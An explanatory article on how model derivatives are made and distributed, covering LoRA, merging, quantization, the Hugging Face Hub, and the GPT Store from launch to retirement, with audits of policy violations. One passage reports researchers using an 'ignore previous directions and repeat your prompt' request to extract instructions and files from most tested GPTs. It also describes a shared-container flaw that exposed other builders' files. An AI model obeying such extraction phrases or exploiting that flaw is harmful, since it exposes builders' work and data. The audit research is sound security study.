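# Fine-tuned model variants and their marketplaces: distribution and quality control in the GPT Store and on Hugging Face

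## How specialised versions of a model are made and distributed

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, consists of a program that does arithmetic and a very long list of numbers it uses, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a huge body of examples. Image generators have weights too. Most of the money spent on a model goes into producing its weights, which contain everything it has learned. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model or change it.

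Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most developers start from a base model, a general-purpose model that someone else has trained. Many base models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their weights and run or change the models. A derivative is any model or assistant made by changing, combining, compressing or configuring an existing model.

Derivatives can have derivatives of their own, and the chain of models from which one descends is its lineage. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the descendants of Granite 3.1, an open-weight model from IBM, and found 146 over five generations. Eighteen were direct children of IBM's model, and only two of those had children of their own. Different people, with different skills and aims, may make each model in a lineage, so a good base model does not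 guarantee a good derivative.

The public gets specialised versions of models through two kinds of outlet. A model hub hosts model files for download. The largest, the Hugging Face Hub, has more than two million public models, according to Hugging Face (2026). An assistant store, such as OpenAI's GPT Store, lists configured assistants that run on the store operator's servers.

### Instructions and attached files

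The simplest way to specialise a model does not change its weights. A custom GPT, the kind of assistant listed in the GPT Store, is ChatGPT plus a configuration. The builder writes instructions in ordinary language, which apply to every conversation, and can attach up to 20 reference files of up to 512 MB each, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. A company might attach its staff handbook and instruct the assistant to answer only from it. The builder also chooses tools, such as web search or image generation, and can connect the assistant to outside services. OpenAI promised in its announcement, *Introducing GPTs*, that building one would require no coding.

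A builder can recommend a model for a GPT but cannot guarantee that the GPT will run on it. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, users may switch to another model, and when OpenAI retires a model, it moves the affected GPTs to a similar current one. Instructions tested on one model can therefore run on another even if the builder changes nothing.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small separate file that changes the model's computations. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

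A model stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and each layer of the model multiplies its input by several of them. Take one matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 16,777,216 weights, and ordinary training would adjust every one. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction to it, on the condition that the correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

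W′ = W + BA

If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, then BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it. B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. The adapter's maker chooses its rank, which is 16 here. In general, the number of values in an adapter for one matrix is the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this count, using a rank of 8 as its example.

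This saving limits the changes the adapter can make. Every row of BA is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A, so the adapter cannot change each weight independently. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a simple correction of this kind. They set B to zero at the start, which makes BA zero, so training begins from exactly the base model.

Their tests supported this assumption. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, an adapter with 0.8 million trainable numbers brought RoBERTa-large to an average score of 89.0, against 88.9 for retraining all 355 million weights. RoBERTa-large is tiny by current standards, though, and the result may not hold for every task. Lertpiya, Khamnuansin and colleagues (2026) warn in *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* that low rank can limit what a model learns, though several successive rounds of LoRA can overcome this.

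Adapters became so common because they are small. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one task from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. A hundred specialised versions that share one copy of the base model take up about 354 GB, whereas a hundred full copies would take up 35 TB. In *hf derivatives monthly*, a table on the Hub, adapters account for 94,320 of the 134,553 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

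An adapter does nothing without its base model, and it needs the right version of it. The user's software can load both, or the publisher can work out W + BA once and publish the sum as a complete model. The sum runs exactly as fast as the original. It also hides the seam: the file no longer separates the correction from the weights that were there before, and only somebody who has W as well can subtract it again. (Developers often call this "merging" the adapter, although no second model is involved.)

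### Full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, and LoRA is a form of it that uses fewer computing resources. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and doesn't restrict the form of the changes, so in principle a developer can change the model more than with LoRA.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, so it produces a new set of weights as large as the original. It also takes far more memory, because the software has to keep running averages for every weight it adjusts. Hu and colleagues report that training GPT-3 this way took 1.2 TB of memory on graphics processors, and that LoRA reduced this to 350 GB.

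The amount of training data varies widely. Some developers use a few thousand worked examples, while the ThaiLLM Project trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion weights, on another 63 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Thai text. Developers call training at this scale continued pre-training.

### Merging

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually with no further training. In the simplest method, every weight in the new model is a weighted average of the weights in the same position in its parents:

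W(merged) = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂, where λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.60 in the other, averaging them equally gives the merged model a weight of 0.40. Counting the first model for three quarters and the second for one quarter gives 0.30. Free software such as MergeKit, described in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), repeats this calculation for every weight, which is quick enough to do without a graphics processor.

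Averaging the weights of two working models may not produce a working model, but it is more likely to if both were trained from the same base. Each parent's weights are then the base weights plus a change, and the merged weights are the base weights plus a weighted average of the changes. According to *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022), plain averaging does well when the parents' weights are already similar, and should do worse when the parents were fully trained on different data.

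Lertpiya and colleagues, of the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank, tried that harder case. They started with three related models: Qwen3-8B, which follows instructions well; the Thai model just described; and a finance model they had fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B. They averaged the first two in equal shares, then all three, and tested the merged models on Thai school exams for grades 9 and 12, questions from the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams and a Thai licensing exam for investment consultants. The table gives the share of correct answers with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

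| Model | Grade 9 | Grade 12 | CFA | Consultant licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.706 | 0.590 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Qwen3-8B + Thai | 0.720 | 0.661 | 0.820 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-8B + Thai + finance | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.852 | 0.840 |

Both merges beat Qwen3-8B on every exam after only a few minutes of averaging. Some of the gains are less certain than they look. The consultant exam, for example, has only 25 questions, so the rise from 0.600 to 0.840 is six more right answers. The team also compared the merges only with Qwen3-8B and did not report the finance model's own scores on these exams, so the table doesn't show whether the three-way merge is better at finance than the finance model that went into it.

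Merging also dilutes the training each model contributes. The finance model descends from Qwen3-8B, so it already contains Qwen's instruction training. Averaging all three models therefore gives the common base plus two thirds of the instruction training, one third of the Thai training and one third of the finance training. In the two-way merge, the Thai share was a half. The smaller Thai share may be why, with reasoning switched off, the grade 12 score fell from 0.623 to 0.572 when the finance model was added, although the grade 9 score rose.

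### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model takes up less memory. It does not add new abilities. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 GB, more than many laptops can spare. At 4 bits per weight, it needs 3.5 GB.

Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so the software has to round. It takes the weights in small blocks and stores one scale for each block. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.137 is stored as the whole number 7 and later read back as 0.14. llama.cpp is a popular free program for running models on ordinary computers. In Q4_0, a simple 4-bit format it uses, each block of 32 weights carries a 16-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight and the 7-billion-weight model to about 3.9 GB. In *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple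 Silicon* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights shrank in this format from 17,463 MB to 5,051 MB, or 29% of its former size, compared with the 25% that going from 16 bits to exactly 4 would give.

The rounding makes a model somewhat worse, by an amount that depends on the model. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) measures this by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). On two larger models, llama.cpp's 4-bit formats raised perplexity by between 1.7% and 4.3%. On a model with 1.7 billion weights, Q4_0 raised it by 14.9%. A user can therefore learn from a "4-bit" label how big the file is, but not much about how well the model still works.

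People often run a compressed, or quantized, copy of a model rather than the original. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) notes that most deployments with llama.cpp use quantized files, and that advice on choosing a format has developed in discussion threads and informal benchmark reports. In a sample of the most downloaded models on the Hub, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Merges made up 1.3% of downloads.

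### Publishing on a hub

Publishers upload the complete weights to a hub for a full fine-tune, a merge or a quantized model, and the adapter's weights with a small configuration file for an adapter. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises publishers to give each variant its own page and to store the weights in a safer file format than the older one, which can carry hidden code.

The model's files come with a model card, a page on which the publisher describes the model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should cover the model's intended uses and limits, training, data and test results. Labels at the top of the card give the licence and the base model, and the Hub uses them to show whether the model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version of another. The publisher supplies all of this information, so the lineage shown on the Hub will be missing or wrong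 if the publisher omits the base model or names the wrong one.

Hugging Face tells newcomers in its course that model cards are not required. Laufer and colleagues found cards on 67% of the 1.86 million models they examined. When a parent model and its child both had cards, the child's was on average about half as long, even though the child had more changes to document. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text.

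Some publishers also gate their models, requiring users to accept terms or get approval before downloading. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must share at least a username and an email address with the publisher, who can ask for more information and can later withdraw access. Meta requires users to fill in a form and accept the licence, then reviews the request, which can take a few days. Gated models account for about 3.6% of downloads in the count by Longpre and colleagues. Gating lets publishers see who has requested a model, but it doesn't check the model's quality.

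The user of a hub receives a copy of the files and runs it on a machine of their own choosing. Hugging Face holds the files first, so it can inspect them before anyone downloads them, and so can any outsider with access. Inspection has its limits, since weights are only numbers and somebody has to run a model to learn how it behaves. After the download Hugging Face cannot see what the user asks the model or what it answers. Nor can it call the copy back: deleting the page, or withdrawing access to a gated model, leaves the files on the user's disk. (There are exceptions. The Hub runs some models itself, through widgets on their pages, and there it is in much the same position as a store.)

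### Publishing in a store

The builder of a custom GPT submits a configuration rather than model weights: the instructions, reference files, choice of tools, and a name and description for the catalogue. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, the company may run automatic checks against its policies before it lists a GPT, and a builder whose GPT fails can change it or, in some cases, appeal. A public GPT must link to a privacy policy if it sends data to outside services through connections the builder created.

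Users get a chat window and no files. Every message goes through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can monitor how people use an assistant, which no hub can do for a model running on someone's laptop. Builders cannot read individual conversations. OpenAI cannot monitor outside services, and the company states that it does not audit or control what they do with the data they receive.

A store's operator can also switch off an assistant for all users at once. OpenAI is due to begin retiring all custom GPTs on 11 December 2026.

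A store is harder for outsiders to check than a hub. A GPT's public page can show its description, tools, ratings and some information about the builder, but OpenAI does not let people who find a GPT through the store view its settings. A researcher who wants to know what the instructions contain, or whether the GPT follows OpenAI's rules, has to question it and infer this from the answers.

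## OpenAI's GPT Store, from launch to retirement

OpenAI controlled every stage of distribution in the GPT Store. It ran the assistants, decided which ones to list and in what order, and promised to pay their builders. The store's history is therefore a good test of how much central distribution can improve quality.

### Opening and listing rules

OpenAI announced custom GPTs in November 2023 at DevDay, its developer conference. They replaced plugins, an earlier product that connected ChatGPT to outside services. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins*, some developers thought plugins were better and asked OpenAI to keep them.

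The company planned to open the store that same month but postponed the opening to December and then January, as OODA Loop reported. The store opened on 10 January 2024, according to HubSpot (2024). At first only paying subscribers could make GPTs or chat with them. OpenAI later let free users chat with them too.

When the store opened, OpenAI announced that users had already created more than 3 million GPTs, a figure repeated in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Review System, Management Tools*. Far fewer were on public display. In March 2024, a team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China counted the GPTs in each of the store's seven named categories. The counts in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) total 16,922. An eighth category, "Other", held the rest. The largest independent catalogue the team knew of had 798,000. The team suggests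 that many of the 3 million were private, which seems likely, since anyone could make a GPT for personal use without sharing it.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, a builder who wanted to list a GPT had to share it with everyone and display either a name or a verified website. GPTs shared only by link did not appear in the store. The GPT also had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies and brand guidelines. OpenAI set up a review system that combined automated checks with human reviewers, and users could report GPTs they thought broke the rules.

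OpenAI said this review was meant to make GPTs follow its policies. It did not promise to test whether a GPT answered well or could do what its description claimed, so a tax assistant that gave bad advice could pass as long as it broke no rule.

### How users found GPTs

Users could search the store or browse its categories. The front page also showed "featured" and "trending" GPTs and some from established companies, such as the design company Canva and the hiking service AllTrails, according to *OpenAI releases the GPT Store, a curated chatbot marketplace*. Each week, OpenAI chose the featured GPTs for being useful and impactful. This was the only part of the original design in which OpenAI chose GPTs on merit, and it could cover only a handful.

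Su and colleagues found several faults with the catalogue. It had no categories for finance, travel or health. Image-making GPTs were listed under "DALL·E", the name of OpenAI's image generator, which meant nothing to users who didn't know it. Many descriptions were too short or general to explain what a GPT could do, and a few were exaggerated. They also complained that users could not see one another's ratings and reviews, although the store's underlying data already included an average rating for each GPT. OpenAI's current pages can show ratings.

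Su and colleagues list eight independent catalogues of GPTs, including GPTStore.AI, which sorted 97,000 GPTs into 48 categories. These made it easier to find a GPT for a specific task, such as legal drafting, but some of the categories overlapped. The catalogues' sizes were also hard to verify. GPTs Hunter advertised 507,000 GPTs, while the team counted 323,000 in its categories.

### What the most popular GPTs had in common

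Su and colleagues collected the 500 GPTs with the most conversations on each day from 9 to 15 March 2024. The table combines their averages for that week with their count of GPTs in each named category.

| Category | GPTs listed | Places in the top 500 | Average conversations | Average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E (images) | 1,091 | 56 | 128,304 | 3.61 |
| Research | 2,376 | 67 | 89,648 | 3.92 |
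| Productivity | 2,978 | 97 | 68,698 | 3.90 |
| Writing | 1,802 | 61 | 66,466 | 4.11 |
| Programming | 1,558 | 57 | 51,167 | 4.19 |
| Lifestyle | 3,570 | 48 | 29,255 | 3.92 |
| Education | 3,547 | 70 | 20,890 | 4.15 |

Builders and users favored different categories. Lifestyle and education had the most GPTs but the fewest conversations per GPT. Image was the smallest category, yet its GPTs made up about a ninth of the top 500 and, based on these averages, had about a quarter of all conversations. Image GPTs also had the lowest average rating.

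Most GPTs fell far short of these numbers. In every category, the team easily found 100 GPTs with fewer than 20 conversations each to sample.

To find out whether better-rated GPTs were used more, the team took the 1,000 most-used GPTs in each of the eight categories and concentrated on those with more than ten ratings. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree:

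ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of GPTs, and d is the difference between a GPT's rank by conversations and its rank by rating. If the two rankings are identical, every d is zero and ρ is 1. If one is the reverse of the other, ρ is −1, and if they are unrelated, ρ is near 0.

The correlations ranged from −0.153 for productivity to 0.071 for education, so there was almost no relationship. The number of conversations did correlate with the number of ratings a GPT had received (0.330 to 0.706), which is unsurprising because a GPT with more users has more people who might rate it.

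The weak link between use and rating may not hold for the whole store, because the sample contained only GPTs that were already among the most used in their category. It left out the thousands that people may have tried once and abandoned because they were bad. Among the popular GPTs in the sample, a newcomer could learn almost nothing from a high conversation count about how satisfied other users were.

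The team also measured how recently GPTs had been updated, dividing the time since a GPT's last update by its total age. A GPT made 100 days ago and last changed 25 days ago scores 0.25. The average for the 100 most-used GPTs was between 0.25 and 0.55, depending on the category. For GPTs with fewer than 20 conversations, it was between 0.83 and 0.96, which means that most builders had stopped updating them soon after making them.

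Su and colleagues conclude that frequent updates help keep users interested. The data fit equally well with use driving updates, since builders have little reason to maintain a GPT that nobody uses. The measure also records only the latest update, so it cannot distinguish a GPT updated weekly from one updated yesterday for the first time in months.

### Payments and inflated counts

At DevDay, OpenAI told builders that the most popular GPTs would earn a percentage of its subscription revenue. By the time the store opened, the plan was for a programme, starting in the first quarter of 2024, that would pay builders in the United States according to how much people used their GPTs. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI launches GPT Store but revenue sharing is still to come* that the mechanism was not ready and that OpenAI had left the criteria for later. It is unclear how much builders eventually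 received. Some sought other income through services such as AdIntelli, which put advertisements into a GPT's answers.

Su and colleagues, citing a search-optimisation guide rather than OpenAI, report that a high conversation count could also help a GPT rise in the search results. Builders therefore had two reasons to inflate their counts. Some used software that imitated a user and sent messages automatically, and others formed groups whose members opened one another's GPTs.

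One GPT, "Scientific Calculator", went from 0 to 25,000 conversations on 15 March 2024 while gaining fewer than 50 ratings. The team suspected manipulation in this case and one other among the 1,000 GPTs they examined. They couldn't prove it from the counts alone, and slower inflation would have been much harder to spot. OpenAI was better placed to check because it could see which accounts sent the messages.

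### Rule-breaking and imitation

OpenAI prohibits GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but builders began adding "girlfriend" bots to the store almost immediately. CDOTrends' *OpenAI Launches GPT Store* reported that after some of these disappeared, others quickly took their place. When Su and colleagues searched for "girlfriend" a few months later, they still found several. They found more by searching for "sweetheart", a synonym that a filter for the word "girlfriend" would miss.

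Searching by hand, the team found eight of the 1,000 GPTs offering services that violated OpenAI's policies, including two virtual girlfriends, two gambling assistants, one that wrote academic papers for users and one that raised copyright problems by using Mickey Mouse. Later audits measured violations more systematically.

GPTs were easy to imitate because users could extract the instructions from most of them. These instructions are often the largest part of a builder's work, and anyone who obtains them can paste them into a new GPT and publish it under another name. Su and colleagues asked each of the 1,000 GPTs to ignore its previous directions and repeat the beginning of its prompt, which worked on 920 of them. Similar requests extracted reference files from 412.

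These rates may be too high for the store as a whole, because the team deliberately favoured GPTs that could run code and handle files. Some of the GPTs that resisted had instructions to watch for suspicious words such as "ignore" and "output".

Careful instructions did not always protect a builder's files, either. When one person opened several GPTs in a row, OpenAI ran them in the same container, a walled-off workspace on its servers. The researchers found that they could use the last GPT opened to list the files of all the others. An attacker could make an insecure GPT, open it after a well-protected one and read the other builder's files. Only OpenAI could fix this, by keeping each GPT's files separate.

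### The retirement

OpenAI closed the store in stages. By 18 August 2026 people with personal accounts could no longer create or publish GPTs, according to a help page quoted in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum. On 11 September OpenAI announced that it planned to retire custom GPTs altogether and help their builders move to plugins, a new product for which it had reused an old name.

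The dates depend on the type of account. They come from OpenAI's help pages and from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

| Account | Can users create new GPTs? | Retirement of existing GPTs |
|---|---|---|
| Personal (Free, Go, Plus and Pro) | No | 11 December 2026 |
| Enterprise | Not since 26 October 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| Enterprise with an approved deferral | Not since 26 October 2026 | 11 February 2027 |
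| FedRAMP (the US government's cloud security programme) | Yes | 11 February 2027 |

OpenAI gives 11 December as the standard retirement date and says the change affects all plans, but it advises users to follow the notice for their own account. Universities on the Edu plan may have other dates. OpenAI has changed its schedule before. It first planned to end the creation of Enterprise GPTs on 25 September, according to Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026). The December date still stood on 2 December, when Blanco's *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (2026) warned users that links to their GPTs would stop working.

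A builder can move a GPT's instructions, reference files and connected apps to a plugin with one button. Digital Matters, going by OpenAI's guidance, lists what stays behind:

- past conversations
- the choice of model
- sharing settings
- custom actions, which are connections to outside services that the builder set up

Replacing a custom action takes the most work, because the builder usually needs a developer to set up an MCP server. This is a program that uses a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, to give ChatGPT access to a service's data and tools. Needing a developer is a big change for a product that appealed to people mainly because it required no code.

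Users may lose more than builders do. The new plugin starts out private, so nobody but its builder can use it until the builder shares it. OpenAI warns in its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* that people who can use a public GPT today may not have access to the plugin that replaces it. If a builder has lost interest, the GPT will disappear. The public pages will also disappear, along with the descriptions and ratings that outside researchers relied on.

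Builders have complained about this on OpenAI's community forum, where a thread about access after the move had 112 replies by mid-November. The software vendor FormWise argues that people who treated a custom GPT as their own product were always renting a feature from OpenAI, which had never promised them more. That is a fair description of the risk, although many builders presumably saw a store with a revenue programme as an invitation to treat their GPTs as their own products.

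### Apps, plugins and their review

OpenAI had been building the replacement for about a year. In October 2025 it introduced apps, which let people use services such as Spotify, Canva and the property site Zillow inside a ChatGPT conversation. It also promised to review submissions and open a directory before the end of the year, according to *OpenAI launches apps inside ChatGPT, with new Apps SDK*.

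The directory opened in December 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI began a separate collection of plugins for Codex, its coding agent, starting with 20 integrations. It later combined the two under the name "plugins" (Alpic, *In ChatGPT-Codex merge, OpenAI combines apps and plugins*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI added a plugin for analysing business data and made plugins available in voice conversations.

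A plugin can contain an MCP server, a set of skills, or both. Skills are instructions for when and how ChatGPT should use the service. To list a plugin in the public directory, a developer uploads the whole package, fixes any problems that automated checks find, and then submits it for review. After approval, the developer decides when to publish.

This review covers more than the GPT Store's did, because a plugin's connection to an outside service is part of the submission, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set rules for it. OpenAI does not audit what outside services do with the data custom GPTs send them, and it still can't inspect everything they do with data from plugins.

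Updates are a weak point. According to OpenAI, a developer must upload a new package to change a plugin's skills or description, but ChatGPT picks up changes to the MCP server automatically, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. Because the server usually runs on the developer's own machines, a developer could win approval for a harmless service and later change what it does without submitting anything. Automated checks seem unlikely to catch every such change.

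OpenAI has also added an "OpenAI Verified" badge for plugins it has reviewed for quality, reliability and usefulness, according to its *Plugins in ChatGPT*. The GPT Store's basic review never assessed these qualities. The badge is optional, so the directory can include plugins without one. The directory also has a "Popular" category, and if OpenAI fills it by counting use, developers will have the same reason to inflate their usage numbers as GPT builders had.

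Reviewers now have harder decisions to make, and not all developers think those decisions are consistent. In November 2026 one developer complained on the forum that OpenAI had rejected a plugin for accepting the names of medications and medical conditions, although similar plugins were already in the directory. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the plugins differently, but developers can't easily tell.

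Companies can add their own checks. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* describes how an administrator could let staff use any GPT from outside the company, only approved ones, or none. Since October 2026, administrators have been able to do much the same with plugins and set different rules for different roles, so an employer can block a plugin that OpenAI has approved. Someone with a personal account has no administrator and depends on OpenAI's review and their own judgement.

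### Why OpenAI made the change

OpenAI's brief explanation is that plugins combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps, so that a builder's guidance can work alongside the tools a task needs. This explains little, because a custom GPT could already combine all three.

GPTs and plugins differ in practice, though less than the announcement suggests. A GPT could use either apps or custom actions, but not both. It also did not use the user's saved memory and started each conversation afresh. Plugins work in ordinary conversations, in Codex and in voice mode, so a developer can build one package for all three.

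Commentators mostly say OpenAI is tidying up its products. Alpic, which sells software to developers, says plugins only package features that ChatGPT already offered separately. Long before the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison had already listed GPTs among the things OpenAI had tried, in his live blog of DevDay in October 2025.

OpenAI seems most likely to have retired the store to simplify its products, since by 2026 it was maintaining several overlapping ways to extend ChatGPT. The store's spam and uneven quality may have made the decision easier, but OpenAI did not mention either in its retirement notice. It also did not say how many people still used custom GPTs, the most useful number for judging whether the store had failed.

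## What audits of the GPT Store found

OpenAI reviewed GPTs before listing them, and several outside research teams tried to measure how much got past that review. They couldn't read a GPT's instructions, so they examined its answers to test questions, the text of its listing, and the technical description of any outside service it connected to. The GPTs they questioned mostly ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o or models of a similar age, so results might differ with ChatGPT's current models.

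### Testing 782 GPTs against OpenAI's rules

*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Technical University of Madrid, describes an automated three-step review of GPTs that is close to an outside version of OpenAI's own. It covers three of OpenAI's rules, which forbid GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, to compromising other people's privacy, or to academic dishonesty.

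A program searched the store for five keywords per rule, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" or "homework", and gathered 821 GPTs in under 25 minutes. The team dropped 19 that had no description and 20 that failed for technical reasons, which left 782.

GPT-4o then read each GPT's title and description and wrote test prompts to suit it. Five were direct requests for something the rule forbids. GPT-4o could also write deceptive prompts, which hide the request in a story or a role, but the team left these out of the main study because the answers were hard to label consistently. When three of the researchers separately labelled a trial set, their agreement was high for direct prompts (0.826, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but close to chance for deceptive ones (0.126).

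In the last step, GPT-4o read each prompt and answer and judged whether the answer broke the rule. OpenAI states each rule in about a sentence, so the team gave GPT-4o longer versions with examples of what was and wasn't allowed. A GPT failed if any of its five answers broke the rule.

To check the judge, one researcher labelled 40 prompts and answers by hand without seeing its verdicts. The judge reached an F1 score of 0.975. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged answers that really break the rule, with recall (R), the share of rule-breaking answers that the judge flags:

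F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Accuracy was also 0.975, or 39 correct out of 40. With only 40 cases, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to over 99%. The test also measured agreement with one researcher applying the team's version of the rules, and OpenAI might interpret its rules differently.

Of the 782 GPTs, 459 (58.7%) gave at least one answer that broke a rule. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic GPTs and 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs.

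The overall figure depends heavily on how many GPTs of each kind the search returned. It is weak evidence about the whole store because the team searched where it expected to find problems. However, a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* gives 58.7% as the rate for custom GPTs in general.

The 98% for romantic GPTs also needs careful interpretation, because OpenAI bans GPTs "dedicated to" romantic companionship, while the judge's longer version of the rule also counted any romantic role-play. The search keywords included "relationship", which could bring up a GPT meant to advise couples. Such a GPT would fail if it played along with one flirtatious request, even though it wasn't dedicated to romance.

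### Why "at least one" rises with the number of prompts

A GPT that gets more test prompts has more chances to fail. Suppose each answer has the same probability p of breaking a rule, and that the answers are independent of one another. The chance of at least one violation in n answers is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, the results are as follows.

| Prompts per GPT | GPTs with at least one violation |
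|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The violation rate per answer is the same in every row, and only the number of prompts changes. A rate of only about 16% would produce the 58.7% figure after five prompts.

Real answers are not independent, so the true rise is slower. A "girlfriend" bot will probably break the rule every time, and a cautious GPT may never break it. If all GPTs were this consistent, one prompt would sort them and further prompts would change nothing. A smaller trial provides some evidence for this, since adding deceptive prompts did not change the verdict on any GPT that had passed the direct ones. Even so, a rate from five prompts is not comparable with a rate from twenty, and 58.7% does not mean that more than half of the answers were bad. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledged that they were testing whether a GPT could produce forbidden content,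 not how often it did.

The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless answers, about 12% of compliant GPTs would fail a five-prompt test. Only 7.4% of the cybersecurity GPTs failed, so the judge must have wrongly flagged less than 2.5% of their harmless answers.

### Faults in the model and faults in the listing

A GPT may break a rule because of something its builder did or because the underlying model already behaves that way. To distinguish these causes, Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same prompts to ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They were able to do this for 688 of the 782 GPTs. The table gives the results for GPT-4, and those for GPT-4o were almost identical.

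| | GPT-4 broke the rule | GPT-4 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT broke the rule | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT complied | 14 | 292 |

The custom GPTs failed on 382 sets of prompts (55.5%) and GPT-4 failed on 362 (52.6%). In 91% of cases where a custom GPT failed, GPT-4 failed too. The researchers conclude that most violations come from the underlying model and that customisation tends to amplify them.

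The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The amplification looks small by this measure, a net difference of 20 sets out of 688, and some of the 48 disagreements are probably noise, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how far an answer goes. Several romantic GPTs took on a full romantic persona or posted links to outside companion services, which GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not do when given comparable prompts.

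The academic cases are the clearest examples of a fault in the model. One of the most popular GPTs in the sample, advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a university essay when asked. Its builder had apparently done nothing to encourage this, and ChatGPT would have written the essay too.

Romance is different because OpenAI's rule is about what a GPT is for. Counting ChatGPT's affectionate reply to one affectionate message as a violation stretches the rule, since one such reply doesn't make it a companion bot. If a builder names a GPT "girlfriend" and promises a relationship in its description, the listing breaks the rule, and a reviewer can see that without prompting the GPT.

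The store reviews listings one by one, but OpenAI can only fix this fault in the model, where one change reaches every GPT at once. If OpenAI removed the document tool, users could still get an essay from thousands of other GPTs or from ChatGPT itself. The fault also puts honest builders in a difficult position, since they have to obey rules that the model they build on does not follow.

Reviewing listings makes more sense for faults that the builder added. A reviewer could send the same prompts to the GPT and to the plain model and look only at the differences. In this sample, that would have cut the number of GPTs needing review from 382 to 34. This comparison would miss a companion bot whenever the plain model also complied with the prompts, so a person or program would still have to read the listings.

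The test was inexpensive. Writing the prompts and judging the answers cost $10.06 for all 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues put five minutes of a human reviewer's time at about $1.25. But OpenAI offered no programming interface for custom GPTs, so the team had to automate a web browser, which broke OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also limited paying users to 50 messages every three hours, so one account would need almost ten days to send 3,910 prompts. OpenAI could run the same test on its own servers without a browser or a message limit.

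An AI judge would work best as a first filter, with people deciding the doubtful cases. In this study, GPT-4o wrote the prompts and marked the answers, and it was also one of the models compared. If it misjudges what counts as cheating, it might leave out prompts that would test for it and also miss wrong answers when marking.

### GPTracker and openly misused GPTs

Questioning a GPT is slow, so Shen, Shen and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany and the software company Flexera started with what builders wrote in their listings. For *GPTRACKER*, they searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024. They collected 755,297 GPTs, far more than any other audit.

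They then looked for misuse in three stages:

1. A small version of GPT-4o read each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions, and scored its risk in eleven forbidden areas, such as fraud, malware and hate speech. It did this three times, and the team took the average.
2. The team kept everything that scored at least 0.70, which left 3,166 GPTs.
3. Two researchers read those listings, and the team counted a GPT as misused only if both agreed.

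The team identified 2,051 misused GPTs from 1,634 builders, about 0.27% of the collection. The largest groups were illegal activity (710), fraud (544) and economic harm (338), which includes gambling. The team found no GPTs offering child sexual abuse material.

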